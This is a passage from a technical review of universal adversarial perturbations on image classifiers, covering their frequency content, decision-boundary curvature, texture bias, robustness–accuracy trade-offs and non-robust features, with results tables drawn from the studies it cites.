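Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues and Park and colleagues interpret repeated runs in opposite ways. In 2016, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues noted that their five GoogLeNet patterns "exhibit a similar pattern", but took the small inner products between them, which mean the patterns are nearly perpendicular, as evidence of diversity. Park and colleagues, who got similar-looking cats from different starting points, doubt that an inner product of pixel values is the right way to measure diversity.

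A small example supports their doubt. If a row of stripes with the values (1, 0, −1, 0, 1, 0, −1, 0) moves one pixel to the right, it becomes (0, 1, 0, −1, 0, 1, 0, −1). The inner product of the two rows is zero, although both show the same stripes. Two perturbations with the same bird heads in different places could be nearly perpendicular for the same reason.

To get more varied perturbations, Park and colleagues added a penalty that pushed the network's internal responses to different perturbations towards being perpendicular. The patterns still looked alike and differed mainly in how their fragments were arranged.

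Comparing a network's responses to perturbations avoids the problem with comparing their pixels. Weng and colleagues used three losses to compute perturbations targeting "goose" on ResNet-50, then gave them to DenseNet-121. The logits for perturbations from different losses had correlations of about 0.9, and the patterns also looked very similar. Correlations were much lower between perturbations computed on different networks. So for a given target, the pattern seems to depend more on the network than on the loss.

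More specific targets did produce distinct patterns. Park and colleagues trained a new network to tell apart the 60 original ImageNet classes within their ten broad ones, then aimed perturbations at the six kinds of bird. One pattern contained the outline of a chicken, another an ostrich's neck, and several had the colours of their species. This required the fine-grained labels. It is still an open question whether a network trained only on the label "bird" contains the same variety, and how to bring it out.

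### Diamond stripes that mean "frog"

Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018), in *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?*, describe such patterns very differently, as "devoid of a clear semantic link" to their classes. They identified directions in image space that push almost any image towards one class, so each direction is a kind of targeted universal perturbation. One direction, which made the network classify CIFAR-10 images as "frog", looked like mild diamond striping, and subtracting it worked as well as adding it. They conclude that the networks use a simpler notion of a class than people assume.

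The difference in datasets can't be the whole explanation. The directions that Jetley and colleagues printed come from networks trained on small images, and a 32 × 32 image has little room for details such as an ostrich's neck. But Park and colleagues also computed perturbations for CIFAR-10, and they thought the recognisable part filled most of the pattern there. The networks also differed, so a direct comparison would require applying both methods to the same network.

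The difference in method seems more important. Jetley and colleagues derived their directions from the curvature of the decision boundary and showed them one at a time, whereas a search for a targeted perturbation can combine many directions. A bird's head could be a sum of patterns that look meaningless separately.

Another of their experiments fits this explanation. Using an AlexNet trained on CIFAR-100, they kept only the part of each photograph that lay within a chosen group of directions, then found the smallest perturbation within that group that changed the label. A small perturbation was enough when people could still recognise the object in what remained of the photograph, but a large one was needed when they could not. The directions the network is most sensitive to therefore also carry much of what people recognise, at least when taken together.

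### Would other people see the birds?

The disagreement may also depend on who looked at the perturbations. No study seems to have asked people to name a universal perturbation's target class, so the reports of birds and of meaningless stripes both rest on the researchers' own impressions. Experiments with other kinds of adversarial image show that such impressions can be unreliable.

In *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (Zhou and Firestone, 2019), people tried to guess the labels that networks had given to strange images. One experiment used photographs with a small patch of visible noise in the corner, and 87% of participants picked the network's label over a random one more often than chance. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers, 2020) recalculated the participants' average agreement with the network as 73%, where guessing would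 give 50%.

Dujmović and colleagues then showed that people's agreement with a network depends heavily on which alternative labels they are offered. They used ten abstract patterns that a network had labelled with over 99% confidence, and offered four labels for each. With randomly chosen wrong labels, people agreed with the network 49.8% of the time. When the wrong labels shared some visible property with the pattern, agreement dropped to 28.5%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. For example, a glowing orange curve looks like a volcano when the other labels are unrelated to it, but less so when "table lamp" is an option. A researcher who already knows that the target is "bird" has no competing label to consider.

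People can nevertheless recognise objects in some magnified perturbations. Menn and colleagues showed participants perturbations averaged over 270 networks, along with a list of 20 classes. Participants chose the correct class 80.7% of the time, compared with 5% by chance. The correct answer was the class of the original photograph, because these untargeted perturbations contained an inverted copy of the object they were meant to hide. A universal perturbation can't copy one particular photograph, so anything people recognised in it would need another source. The ten classes that Park and colleagues used would suit a similar test of universal perturbations, since "dog", "feline" and "monkey" would all be plausible answers for a blurry, furry head.

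## How can a faint pattern outweigh a whole image?

A universal perturbation at the usual Euclidean budget has about 4% of an average photograph's norm, and so about 0.16% of its energy (the sum of squared values). Yet the network's output often depends more on the perturbation than on the photograph. The main explanation is that most of a photograph's energy is in gradual changes in brightness, while much of the perturbation's is in finer detail, to which the network is more sensitive.

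Spatial frequency measures how quickly brightness changes across a picture. Stripes that go from light to dark and back five times across the picture have a frequency of five cycles. The Fourier transform rewrites any picture as a sum of striped waves with different frequencies, directions and strengths. A clear sky consists mostly of low-frequency waves, while fur, gravel and sharp edges also contain high-frequency ones. A picture 224 pixels wide can hold at most 112 cycles across its width, because each cycle takes up at least two pixels, one light and one dark.

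If a photograph had only 0.16% of its energy at the frequencies a perturbation uses, the two would be equally strong there. The perturbation looks faint to us because the photograph has so much energy at other frequencies.

### How a filter amplifies a faint wave

Suppose every pixel in a row has the value 100, and a filter doubles each pixel and subtracts its two neighbours. The output is zero everywhere, because 200 − 100 − 100 = 0. If we add a faint pattern that alternates between +10 and −10, the output alternates between +40 and −40. The filter has removed the brightness of the row and made the pattern four times as strong.

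Filters in real networks are more varied, but sliding a filter across a picture always changes only a wave's strength and position, not its frequency. Tsuzuku and Sato (2018), in *On the Structural Sensitivity of Deep Convolutional Networks*, used this to analyse a simplified network with only convolutional layers, no nonlinear steps, and pictures that wrap around at the edges. They proved that a single wave, with some mixture of colours, is among the inputs that such a network amplifies most.

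Real networks are not linear, so the idea was also tested on ImageNet. A single chosen wave, added to every photograph at the usual budget of 10, changed 34.6% of labels on GoogLeNet, 36.8% on DenseNet, 38.7% on ResNet50 and 49.7% on VGG16, compared with 8% to 12% for random noise. On smaller datasets, networks without convolutional layers were mostly much less sensitive to single waves, so convolution seems to be part of the cause.

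High frequency alone doesn't make a perturbation effective at changing labels. Random noise spreads its energy evenly over all frequencies, so most of it is high-frequency, yet it changes few labels. Each wave gets only a tiny share of the energy, whereas a structured pattern can concentrate its energy on the waves the network responds to most.

### Separating frequency from strength

In their 2021 steganography paper, Zhang and colleagues tested whether frequency matters independently of strength. They extracted a narrow band of frequencies from a picture, scaled it to a chosen strength and added it to a photograph. They compared the logits for the sum with those for each part. As expected, stronger bands had more influence on the logits for the sum, but so did higher-frequency bands of equal strength. They concluded that frequency has a larger effect than strength, although that ranking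 depends on the range over which each varies.

They also made hybrid images by combining the low frequencies of one photograph with the high frequencies of another. People tend to see the low-frequency photograph in these hybrids. The table shows how often VGG19 gave the correct label for each part, alone and in the hybrid. The cutoff is the frequency that separates the two parts, measured in cycles across the picture.

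| Cutoff | High frequencies alone | Low frequencies alone | High-frequency label in hybrid | Low-frequency label in hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 cycles | 23.1% | 16.1% | 16.0% | 0.9% |
| 10 cycles | 31.1% | 10.6% | 20.4% | 0.5% |
| 8 cycles | 41.8% | 6.1% | 26.5% | 0.3% |
| 6 cycles | 53.3% | 3.0% | 34.3% | 0.2% |

The first row is the most informative because the two parts have fairly similar accuracy when shown alone. In the hybrid, the high-frequency part keeps about 69% of its accuracy and the low-frequency part only about 5%. Still, VGG19 predicted neither photograph's label for more than four fifths of these hybrids, so the high-frequency photograph often disrupts the output without determining it.

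A related experiment suggests why a hidden signal would need fine detail. Zhang and colleagues trained one network to hide a secret picture inside an ordinary photograph and another to recover it. In a simplified version, they just made the secret picture ten times fainter. The second network could recover this faint picture when it was shown by itself, but not after it was added to a photograph. When the first network learned its own encoding, it turned the secret picture into a fine-grained pattern, and recovery worked. Recovery failed again when they replaced the photograph with random noise, which also has a lot of fine detail.

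### Are universal perturbations strictly high-frequency?

Zhang and colleagues describe universal perturbations that fool a network on most images as "a strictly high-frequency (HF) phenomenon". To test this claim, they computed perturbations with a high-pass filter, which removes low frequencies. On VGG19, the filter removed every wave with fewer than 30 cycles in both directions, leaving only patterns that repeat within about 7.5 pixels in at least one direction.

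| Network | Fooling rate without a filter | Fooling rate with a high-pass filter |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 94.36% | 91.1% |
| GoogLeNet | 86.03% | 84.4% |
| VGG16 | 92.58% | 92.3% |
| VGG19 | 94.4% | 90.1% |
| ResNet152 | 86.67% | 78.4% |

Removing low frequencies barely lowers the fooling rate on VGG16 but lowers it by more than eight percentage points on ResNet152. When Zhang and colleagues instead removed high frequencies, or penalised patterns that weren't smooth, the fooling rate dropped considerably. Fine detail is therefore enough for a strong attack, and coarse patterns do much worse, but these tests don't show that an unrestricted search uses only high frequencies.

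Tsuzuku and Sato measured how sensitive four ImageNet networks are to waves of every frequency. The networks were most sensitive to middle frequencies and fairly robust to the highest. The 2016 perturbations of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues seemed to exploit the frequencies to which the networks were sensitive.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as "high" frequency. A high-pass filter with a cutoff of 30 cycles removes only about 7% of the wave components, and much of what remains would count as middle frequency on a scale that extends to 112 cycles. So both groups could be describing similar patterns.

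The recognisable birds and cars that Park and colleagues found are compatible with a weaker version of the claim, because sharp outlines contain high frequencies and people can recognise a bird from a line drawing. The colours of particular bird species are harder to explain, because an evenly coloured area is mostly low-frequency. Nobody seems to have tested whether the high-frequency part of one of those "bird" perturbations, on its own, still looks like a bird and still produces the label.

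### Is it because networks prefer texture?

Texture is often fine-grained, so Zhang and colleagues relate their results to a 2019 study by Geirhos and colleagues. That study used pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. Networks trained on ImageNet usually chose the label that matched the texture, while people chose the label that matched the shape. If networks depend on texture, a faint texture spread over the whole picture might well override the object.

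If this explanation is right, a network trained to use shape should be harder to fool. Co, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Universal Adversarial Robustness of Texture and Shape-Biased Models*. They compared ResNet50 networks trained on ImageNet, on Stylized-ImageNet, which replaces the original textures with uninformative ones, and on both datasets. For each network, they computed a universal perturbation within the usual budget of 10.

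| Training data | Accuracy on unperturbed images | Accuracy with the network's own universal perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.13% | 7.50% |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 60.18% | 7.65% |
| Both | 74.59% | 8.33% |

Shape training barely changed how vulnerable the network was, but it changed how the perturbations looked, even for the same target class. A perturbation computed on one network was also less effective on the others. Co and colleagues conclude that the training changed which features the network was vulnerable to without making it less vulnerable. Combining the three networks by majority vote raised the lowest accuracy to 20.37%, but none of the perturbations in that test were computed against the combined system, so its worst-case accuracy is probably lower.

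The texture finding is disputed. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, point out that the textures in the original experiment also contained bits of shape and covered the background as well as the object. They removed one cue at a time instead of making cues compete. An ordinary ResNet50 kept 80% of its accuracy after they smoothed away texture and 83% after they shuffled the picture in a 3 × 3 grid, which disrupts the overall shape. It kept only 28% with a 6 × 6 grid, which also breaks up local shapes.

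Their smoothing filter left about half of the high-frequency energy in place, so the 80% probably understates how much the network uses texture. The drop from 83% to 28% is still large. The squares are about 75 pixels wide in the coarser grid and about 37 in the finer one, so the network seems to need intact parts of an object at roughly that scale. The most successful patches in Park and colleagues' study, which looked most like the target class, were 80 pixels wide. Local shapes like these have sharp edges, so they contain high frequencies without being texture. A network can therefore be sensitive to fine detail without being biased towards texture.

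### Stripes, checkerboards and other patterns nobody optimised

If networks are broadly sensitive to certain frequencies, patterns with the right scale should fool them without a search. Co, Muñoz-González and Lupu (2019), in *Sensitivity of Deep Convolutional Networks to Gabor Noise*, tested patterns made of many small, soft-edged groups of stripes, because convolutional networks trained on photographs develop similar-looking filters. With a maximum pixel change of 12, a typical randomly chosen pattern changed 55.5% of VGG-19's labels, 46.8% of ResNet-50's and 34.9% of Inception v3's. Random noise with the same maximum changed 21.0%, 25.8% and 13.2%, respectively.

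In their 2021 follow-up, Zhang and colleagues used even simpler patterns but a much larger budget, about 25 out of 255. A checkerboard lowered the average accuracy of eight networks to 25.3%, vertical stripes to 32.3% and horizontal stripes to 35.9%, while uniform noise left it at 67.3%. The effect varied widely between networks. Under the checkerboard, accuracy was 3.1% for VGG-19 and 50.5% for SENet.

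Accuracy doesn't show whether these patterns push images towards a dominant label. In *Procedural Noise Adversarial Examples for Black-Box Attacks on Deep Convolutional Networks*, Co, de Maupeou and Muñoz-González (2018) counted the predicted labels for 1,000 Gabor patterns and 1,000 patterns of Perlin noise, which film-makers use to imitate natural textures, at a perturbation budget of 16. The most common wrong label covered at most 9% of the images for about 90% of the Gabor patterns, and at most 10% for about 80% of the Perlin patterns.

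These shares are far above the 0.1% expected by chance but far below the 90% for "brain coral" on VGG16. Even one of the most concentrated Gabor patterns falls short of the one-third threshold that Vadillo and colleagues used for dominance. It made Inception v3 misclassify 61.8% of images, and 37.8% of those, or about 23% of all images, became "window screen". Another pattern caused nearly as many errors, 58.9%, but its top label, "quilt", accounted for only 6.0% of the affected images.

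Sensitivity to frequency can explain why a faint pattern disrupts so many predictions, but a strong dominant label usually requires a pattern that fits one class very well. The gradient searches find such patterns, while random patterns seldom fit a class that well. Fitting a class may partly involve looking like it. Perlin noise often led to the labels "brain coral", "maze" and "shower curtain", and its winding bands look rather like the first two.

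The results also complicate the frequency account, because finer patterns were not always more effective. Gabor patterns with wider stripes tended to fool every network more, with correlations between 0.52 and 0.90, while Perlin patterns with thinner bands tended to work better on the networks without adversarial training.

### Why some photographs resist

If a perturbation can outweigh a photograph because photographs have little fine detail, it should change the predicted label less often when a photograph has a lot of it. The failures are not random, since different perturbations for VGG16 fail to change the label on mostly the same images.

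Many of the same images resist attack on different networks. When Zhang and colleagues attacked each network with its own perturbation, 1,309 images resisted on VGG16, and 1,046 of these also resisted on GoogLeNet, compared with about 124 expected by chance. The frequency account would also explain why resistant images tend to contain many edges or repeated patterns.

That description comes from looking at the images after the attack, and another property could explain the overlap. Networks recognise some photographs by wide margins, and those should be harder to fool whatever their frequency content. In the Gabor experiments, photographs varied widely in how easily they were fooled. On VGG-19, a quarter of the images changed their label under at most 18.4% of the patterns, while another quarter did so under at least 90.0%.

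A better test selects images by frequency before the attack. Zhang and colleagues did this with a measure based on entropy:

E(z) = −Σ P(z) log P(z)

Here z runs over the wave components of the picture, and P(z) can be read as each component's share of the total. If one of four components has 97% of the total and the others 1% each, the entropy is about 0.17. If each has 25%, it is 1.39. Photographs hold most of their energy at low frequencies, so a more even spread usually means more high-frequency content. (The measure would fail for a very fine checkerboard, which has high frequency but low entropy, because nearly all its energy is in a few components.)

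At VGG19's sixth convolutional layer, the similarity between the network's activity on clean and perturbed images was about 0.9 for high-entropy images and about zero for low-entropy ones. This is the best evidence that fine detail in a photograph protects it from the perturbation, although other differences between the two groups could also explain the result.

Zhang and colleagues also ranked the 1,000 ImageNet classes by entropy and by attack success, and report a cosine similarity of 0.68 between the rankings as further support. That number is hard to interpret because, if they used ranks from 1 to 1,000 without subtracting the average, two unrelated rankings would have a similarity of about 0.75.

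Removing fine detail from the photographs is a more direct test. Zhang and colleagues did this before adding a checkerboard, and the average accuracy of the eight networks fell from 25.3% to 20.8%. But the same filtering lowered accuracy from 67.3% to 48.1% when they added uniform noise instead, so the loss of detail itself probably caused much of the drop with the checkerboard. On VGG-19, filtering slightly raised accuracy with the checkerboard, from 3.1% to 5.5%.

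### Frequency in newer networks

Vision transformers may be vulnerable at different frequencies from convolutional networks. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs*, computed image-specific perturbations and filtered the perturbed images to include progressively higher frequencies. When only low frequencies were present, convolutional networks were nearly as accurate on perturbed images as on clean ones, while transformers already showed a gap of 10 to 20 percentage points. The attacks on transformers thus worked mainly through low and middle frequencies, and those on convolutional networks through middle and high ones.

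These experiments used small images, some only 32 pixels wide. An image of that width can hold at most 16 cycles across it, so its "high" frequencies would count as fairly low in an ImageNet photograph. If the difference carries over to universal perturbations, high-pass filtering should weaken them more on transformers than on VGG16. The DeiT networks, which also show strong dominant labels, would be good for testing this.

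How a network is trained may matter as much as its design. Burgert and colleagues found that after they shuffled local shapes, a ResNet50 trained with a modern recipe kept 62% of its accuracy, while an ordinary ResNet50 kept 28% and a vision transformer kept 64%. A CLIP model kept 76%, the same as people.

Models that combine images with language vary even more. In *Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Hernández-Cámara, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2025) showed eight such models faint noise at different frequencies and asked whether they could see a pattern. The correlation between a model's sensitivity curve and the human one ranged from 0.31 to 0.86. Both extremes came from Qwen2.5-VL, in its 7-billion and 3-billion-parameter versions. The answers also depended on the wording of the question. The curves helped predict how well the models coped with filtered and adversarial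 images, so the frequencies at which a universal perturbation works best may have to be measured separately for each model.

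## Does the network use the same image directions to classify correctly?

Jetley and colleagues argued in 2018 that the patterns that most easily change a network's predictions are also the ones it relies on to classify correctly. If so, engineers could not remove the network's sensitivity to these patterns without making it worse at recognising ordinary photographs. They could if universal perturbations exploited a quirk that played no part in recognition.

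Their study is about directions in image space. A direction is a fixed pattern of pixel changes, and moving an image along it means adding a multiple of that pattern to the image. A 32 × 32 colour image consists of 3,072 numbers, so it can move in 3,072 mutually perpendicular directions.

### Finding the directions

The method builds on two earlier studies of the decision boundary. In *Classification regions of deep neural networks*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2017) found that near CIFAR-10 images the boundary was almost flat in most directions and clearly curved in a few. The curved directions were largely the same across images, and two small convolutional networks, LeNet and Network-in-Network, were much more sensitive to changes along them. On LeNet, the part of an image-specific perturbation that lay within the 200 most curved shared directions had 64% of the full perturbation's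 length, compared with 25% for random noise.

An image moving parallel to a flat decision boundary never crosses it, but if the boundary curves around the image, moving sideways in either direction can cross it. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2017), in *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations*, proved that small universal perturbations exist if the boundary curves this way in the same directions for most images. They found such shared directions for LeNet using only 100 images, and random combinations of them changed nearly 85% of the network's labels.

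Jetley and colleagues adapted this method to one class at a time. For "frog", it works as follows:

1. Take each image that the network doesn't label "frog" and use DeepFool to move it to the boundary with "frog".
2. At that point, compute the second derivatives of the gap between the "frog" logit and the current class's logit. These measure how the slope of the gap changes as the image moves.
3. Average the second derivatives over all the images.
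4. Find the perpendicular directions in which this average is most positive, most negative and closest to zero.

Moving the image either way along a strongly positive direction tends to shift the gap in favour of "frog". Moving it along a strongly negative direction shifts the gap against "frog", and moving it along a flat direction hardly changes the gap.

These networks are built from linear pieces, so their exact second derivatives are zero or undefined. The researchers estimated curvature from the change in the gradient over a small step, so their measurements describe a smoothed version of the boundary.

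### What happens to the class score

Jetley and colleagues moved images along these directions on four networks: LeNet for the handwritten digits of MNIST, Network-in-Network and AlexNet for CIFAR-10, and VGG for CIFAR-100. For each network, they picked a target class at random. As images moved along that class's most positively curved direction, the typical target logit came to exceed the highest other logit, and a growing share of images received the target label. Along the most negatively curved direction, images of the target class lost their label. The flat directions had almost no effect over a wide range.

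They also plotted the "frog" logit separately for many images. The curves had nearly the same shape and differed mainly in height. This suggests that the logit is approximately a sum of two parts, a property called additive separability:

F(x) ≈ G(x_d) + H(x_rest)

Here x_d is the image's component along the direction d, or how much of the pattern the image already contains, and x_rest is everything else in the image. Adding the pattern at strength s changes only the first part, so the logit rises by

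G(x_d + s) − G(x_d)

The rise depends on the image only through x_d. Suppose that G(s) = s²/100. At strength 40, the pattern adds 16 to the "frog" logit of an image with no component along d. It adds 20 if the image's component is 5, and 12 if it is −5. If the other logits stay the same, the network will classify every image in this range as "frog" if its "frog" logit trailed the highest logit by less than 12, whatever the image shows. Subtracting the pattern gives the same range of increases, because squaring removes the sign.

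The real curves were also roughly symmetrical. Jetley and colleagues suggest this is because a class can appear with either contrast, as with a black bird or a white bird against a blue sky. They also attribute dominant labels to the link between directions and classes, though this doesn't explain which label dominates.

For one pattern to have a similar effect on most images, the images should differ little along d, and there is some evidence that they do. Fawzi and colleagues took the difference between two randomly chosen images and kept only the part within LeNet's 200 curved directions. That part had 10% of the difference's original length, compared with 25% for random noise. Real images therefore vary unusually little in the directions to which the network is most sensitive, which helps explain how a faint pattern can affect the classification more than the content of a photograph does.

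The evidence for separability comes mostly from how the curves look, and some of the steps were large. The CIFAR-10 curves extend to a strength of about 1,500. If pixel values run from 0 to 255, a strength of 1,000 changes each value by about 18 on average, compared with the usual limit of 10. The curves are good evidence that the network responds similarly across different images, but a faint attack may need to combine several directions.

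### Classifying with only some of the directions

Jetley and colleagues tested whether the networks need these directions by keeping only the part of each image that lay within a chosen number of them per class. They measured accuracy as that number grew.

They plotted the results for the same four networks. In many cases, a relatively small number of the most curved directions was enough for the network to make most of its usual decisions. Accuracy was much lower with the same number of flat directions. The sign of the curvature made little difference. With the most curved directions, accuracy was nearly the same on training and test images, so what the network had learned along those directions applies to new images.

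The researchers then measured how much of various perturbations lay within the same groups of directions. The groups that preserved accuracy also contained most of the length of both image-specific and universal perturbations.

A simpler method, which extracts the singular vectors of a collection of DeepFool perturbations, as in the speech experiments, gave much the same accuracy curves. It needs no second derivatives, which made it practical to study AlexNet on ImageNet, although the perturbations first had to be shrunk to fit in memory. Accuracy levelled off at 49.4% with all the directions from 100 × 100 perturbations and at 51.3% with all those from 120 × 120 perturbations, about what AlexNet reaches on photographs shrunk to the same sizes. These final accuracies are little evidence of which directions matter most, because they were measured with all the directions included.

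A conference reviewer of Jetley and colleagues' paper pointed out that the same thing happens in linear classifiers. In a linear classifier, each logit is a weighted sum of pixel values, and a direction that can't change any logit can't help to classify an image or to fool the classifier, so some overlap is unavoidable. The more informative result is that the directions the network is most sensitive to account for so much of its accuracy.

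Even that doesn't prove that each vulnerable direction is useful. A group could contain one direction that separates frogs from ships and another that changes labels but carries no information about either class. Keeping the group would then preserve accuracy through the first direction and vulnerability through the second. Accuracy and vulnerability increased together as the groups grew, which makes this less likely, but removing directions one at a time would be a better test.

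### Does robustness have to cost accuracy?

Jetley and colleagues conclude that suppressing a network's response to these directions must lower its accuracy, and that the network will still be vulnerable along the remaining directions. To illustrate this, they removed fine detail from 2,000 ImageNet photographs by shrinking and re-enlarging them before AlexNet classified them. They did the same with perturbed copies of the photographs. They had computed these perturbations with DeepFool without the resizing step, then multiplied them by up to ten.

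| Width after shrinking | Accuracy on clean images | Fooling rate, original strength | Twice as strong | Five times | Ten times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 227 pixels (no shrinking) | 57.75% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 200 pixels | 55.80% | 32.75% | 77.25% | 94.35% | 97.65% |
| 150 pixels | 53.50% | 35.55% | 58.35% | 89.25% | 95.65% |
| 120 pixels | 51.75% | 36.15% | 49.80% | 82.95% | 92.90% |
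| 100 pixels | 48.10% | 41.65% | 49.25% | 74.80% | 88.30% |

Shrinking the images to 200 pixels blocks two thirds of the original attacks and lowers accuracy by only two points. But making the perturbations five times stronger restores nearly all of their effect, and their norm is still only about 1% of the average image's. The fooling rates also include labels that the resizing alone changed, which probably explains why the rate at the original strength rises as the images get smaller.

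AlexNet had not learned to classify resized photographs, so part of its lost accuracy could come from unfamiliarity. Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020), in *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries*, show that this effect can be large. When they removed the high frequencies from CIFAR-10 images, an ordinary DenseNet-121 network classified only 27.45% of them correctly. A network they trained on filtered images from the start reached 89.67%, about three points below normal, and had become largely insensitive to high-frequency perturbations. Suppressing directions in a finished network can thus lower accuracy far more than training a network to do without them.

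Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues otherwise support the link between useful and vulnerable directions. In artificial data with 100 dimensions, of which only one was informative, the boundary was typically 2.5 units away along the informative direction and 12.4 units away along the nearest perpendicular one. When they swapped the low and high frequencies in ImageNet photographs and trained a new network, the sensitive directions largely swapped too, so they depend on the data and not just on the architecture. (The original ImageNet network was most sensitive to low frequencies, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that universal perturbations are strictly high-frequency. This test used image-specific perturbations, however.)

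Adversarial training changes the network itself and usually lowers its accuracy. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared adversarially trained models with ordinary models of the same architecture, or of a closely related one when no figure for the same architecture was available.

| Dataset and perturbation limit | Models compared | Average accuracy difference on clean images | Same architecture only |
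|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, maximum norm 8/255 | 96 | −7.6 points | −7.9 points |
| CIFAR-10, Euclidean norm 0.5 | 20 | −3.5 points | −4.0 points |
| CIFAR-100, maximum norm 8/255 | 38 | −17.5 points | −14.0 points |
| ImageNet, maximum norm 4/255 | 30 | −8.5 points | −8.5 points |

On two of the four benchmarks, the best result was 0.4 points above the matched baseline. Neither is a clean counterexample, because the CIFAR-10 model could only be compared with a related architecture, and the ImageNet baselines came from the original training recipes, not later improved ones.

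Adversarial training also reduces clean accuracy less than it used to. The average clean accuracy of the adversarially trained ImageNet models rose from 62.6% for those published in 2019 to 77.4% for those from 2024, the latest year in the comparison. The best ordinary model improved only from 87.5% to 91.0% over the same period.

Accuracy and robustness can improve together. In *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026), giving clean CIFAR-10 images more weight in training raised a ResNet-18's clean accuracy from 92.08% to 92.77%, and its accuracy under perturbations of 8/255 from 43.45% to 44.85%. On a larger network, the same change raised clean accuracy but lowered robustness. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) describes a loss of clean accuracy as a common effect of making networks robust.

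Robust models lose accuracy on average, but the loss varies too much to be a fixed law. Jetley and colleagues allowed that a more fundamental change to the architecture or the training might avoid it. The models in the table also have to resist image-specific perturbations, which is harder than resisting universal ones, so protection against universal perturbations alone might reduce accuracy less.

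### A similar claim without curvature

Zhang and colleagues also hold that a universal perturbation acts as a feature regardless of which image it is added to. They present their account as an alternative that doesn't depend on the shape of the decision boundary.

The two accounts are closer than this suggests, because Jetley and colleagues got similar accuracy curves from singular vectors of DeepFool perturbations, without measuring curvature. Curvature may still matter for fooling the network. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found in 2017 that random patterns from the curved directions fooled LeNet more often than patterns built from the shortest paths to the boundary, which DeepFool approximates.

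More importantly, the accounts differ in what they imply about unperturbed images. If Jetley and colleagues are right, the network responds to the same patterns in those images and needs the patterns to classify correctly. The logit comparisons by Zhang and colleagues don't test this.

The accounts also differ on what happens to the image's own contribution. Under additive separability, the image still adds its usual evidence, but the perturbation adds more. This is compatible with the low correlations between the logits of clean and perturbed photographs. It also predicts that if the perturbed photograph's logits are the sum of two uncorrelated lists, one from the photograph and one from the perturbation, the two lists' squared correlations with that sum will add up to 1.

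They add up to 0.91 for the lorikeet with the "sea lion" perturbation, although the very large "sea lion" logit may account for much of that, and to only 0.45 for the water tower with an untargeted perturbation. So simple addition does not seem to explain a good deal of what AlexNet does with the water tower image, unless the blank background behind the perturbation distorts the comparison.

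## Do universal perturbations contain non-robust features?

Ilyas and colleagues interpret the patterns that Jetley and colleagues found as non-robust features. Such features help to predict a picture's true label, but a small perturbation can reverse their link to that label. This interpretation is a claim about photographs as well as networks, because if a universal "bird" perturbation exploits a non-robust feature, traces of that feature must appear more often in ordinary bird photographs than in other photographs.

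To test this, researchers train a new network on pictures in which only the perturbation predicts the label, then check whether it can classify ordinary photographs.

### Useful, robust and non-robust

Ilyas and colleagues state their definitions for two classes, with labels y = −1 and y = +1. They write f(x) for the value of a feature f on a picture x, and scale it so that its mean is 0 and its variance is 1. A feature is useful if, for some positive ρ,

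E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ

where E is the average over all pictures. If the two classes are equally common, the left side is the correlation between the feature and the label. The feature is robustly useful if it remains useful after the worst allowed perturbation δ of each picture:

E[ min over δ of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ

A useful, non-robust feature meets the condition for usefulness but not the condition for robustness, even with γ = 0.

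Suppose a feature f is a weighted sum of pixel values, with weights w. A perturbation of Euclidean norm ε can lower y · f(x) by at most ε‖w‖. If ε‖w‖ is 0.5, a feature with a usefulness of 0.9 still has 0.4 in the worst case, so it is robust. A feature with a usefulness of 0.3 drops to −0.2, so an attacker can make it point to the wrong class on average. Ordinary training rewards a network for using both features, since both improve its accuracy.

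The definition is somewhat too broad. A mixture of a robust, useful feature and a fragile, useless one could count as useful and non-robust, even though its fragile part predicts nothing. In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) accept this point but argue that such mixtures can't explain their training results, because a perturbation would flip only the useless part, and a network that learned from that part would do badly on ordinary pictures.

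### Training on labels that look wrong

The main experiment by Ilyas and colleagues starts with a ResNet-50 network trained in the ordinary way. They use it to build a new training set:

1. Take a training image and choose a target label for it.
2. Compute a small image-specific perturbation that makes the network give the image that label.
3. Save the perturbed image with the target as its label, and discard the original label.

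An image of a dog with a perturbation towards "cat" still looks like a dog, but it is now labelled "cat". The researchers then train a new network from scratch on these images and test it on unperturbed images with correct labels.

The targets were either random or shifted labels. With random labels, the visible object gives no information about the target. With shifted labels, every class receives the label of the next class in the list, so a network that learns from the visible objects will learn the wrong label for every class. The table gives accuracy on ordinary test images for CIFAR-10 and for a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes.

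| Training data | CIFAR-10 | Nine-class ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed images, random labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed images, shifted labels | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Chance on CIFAR-10 is 10%, so the new networks learned a great deal from perturbations that people can hardly see. Engstrom and colleagues explain why this would not happen if the perturbations only exploited quirks of the original network. If that network gave a large weight to a pattern that doesn't help with natural images, the perturbations would contain that pattern. The new network would then learn to depend on it and would have poor accuracy on natural images.

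A control with an adversarially trained model supports their interpretation. Small perturbations rarely change such a model's predictions, so perturbations computed on it should add few predictive non-robust features. When Ilyas and colleagues trained a new network on images with these perturbations and shifted labels, it classified only 5.8% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images correctly and gave 65.5% the next class's label. It had learned to associate the visible objects with the shifted labels. When the perturbations came from the ordinary network instead, the new network classified 43.7% correctly and gave 16.2% the next class's label, so it relied more on the perturbations than on the objects.

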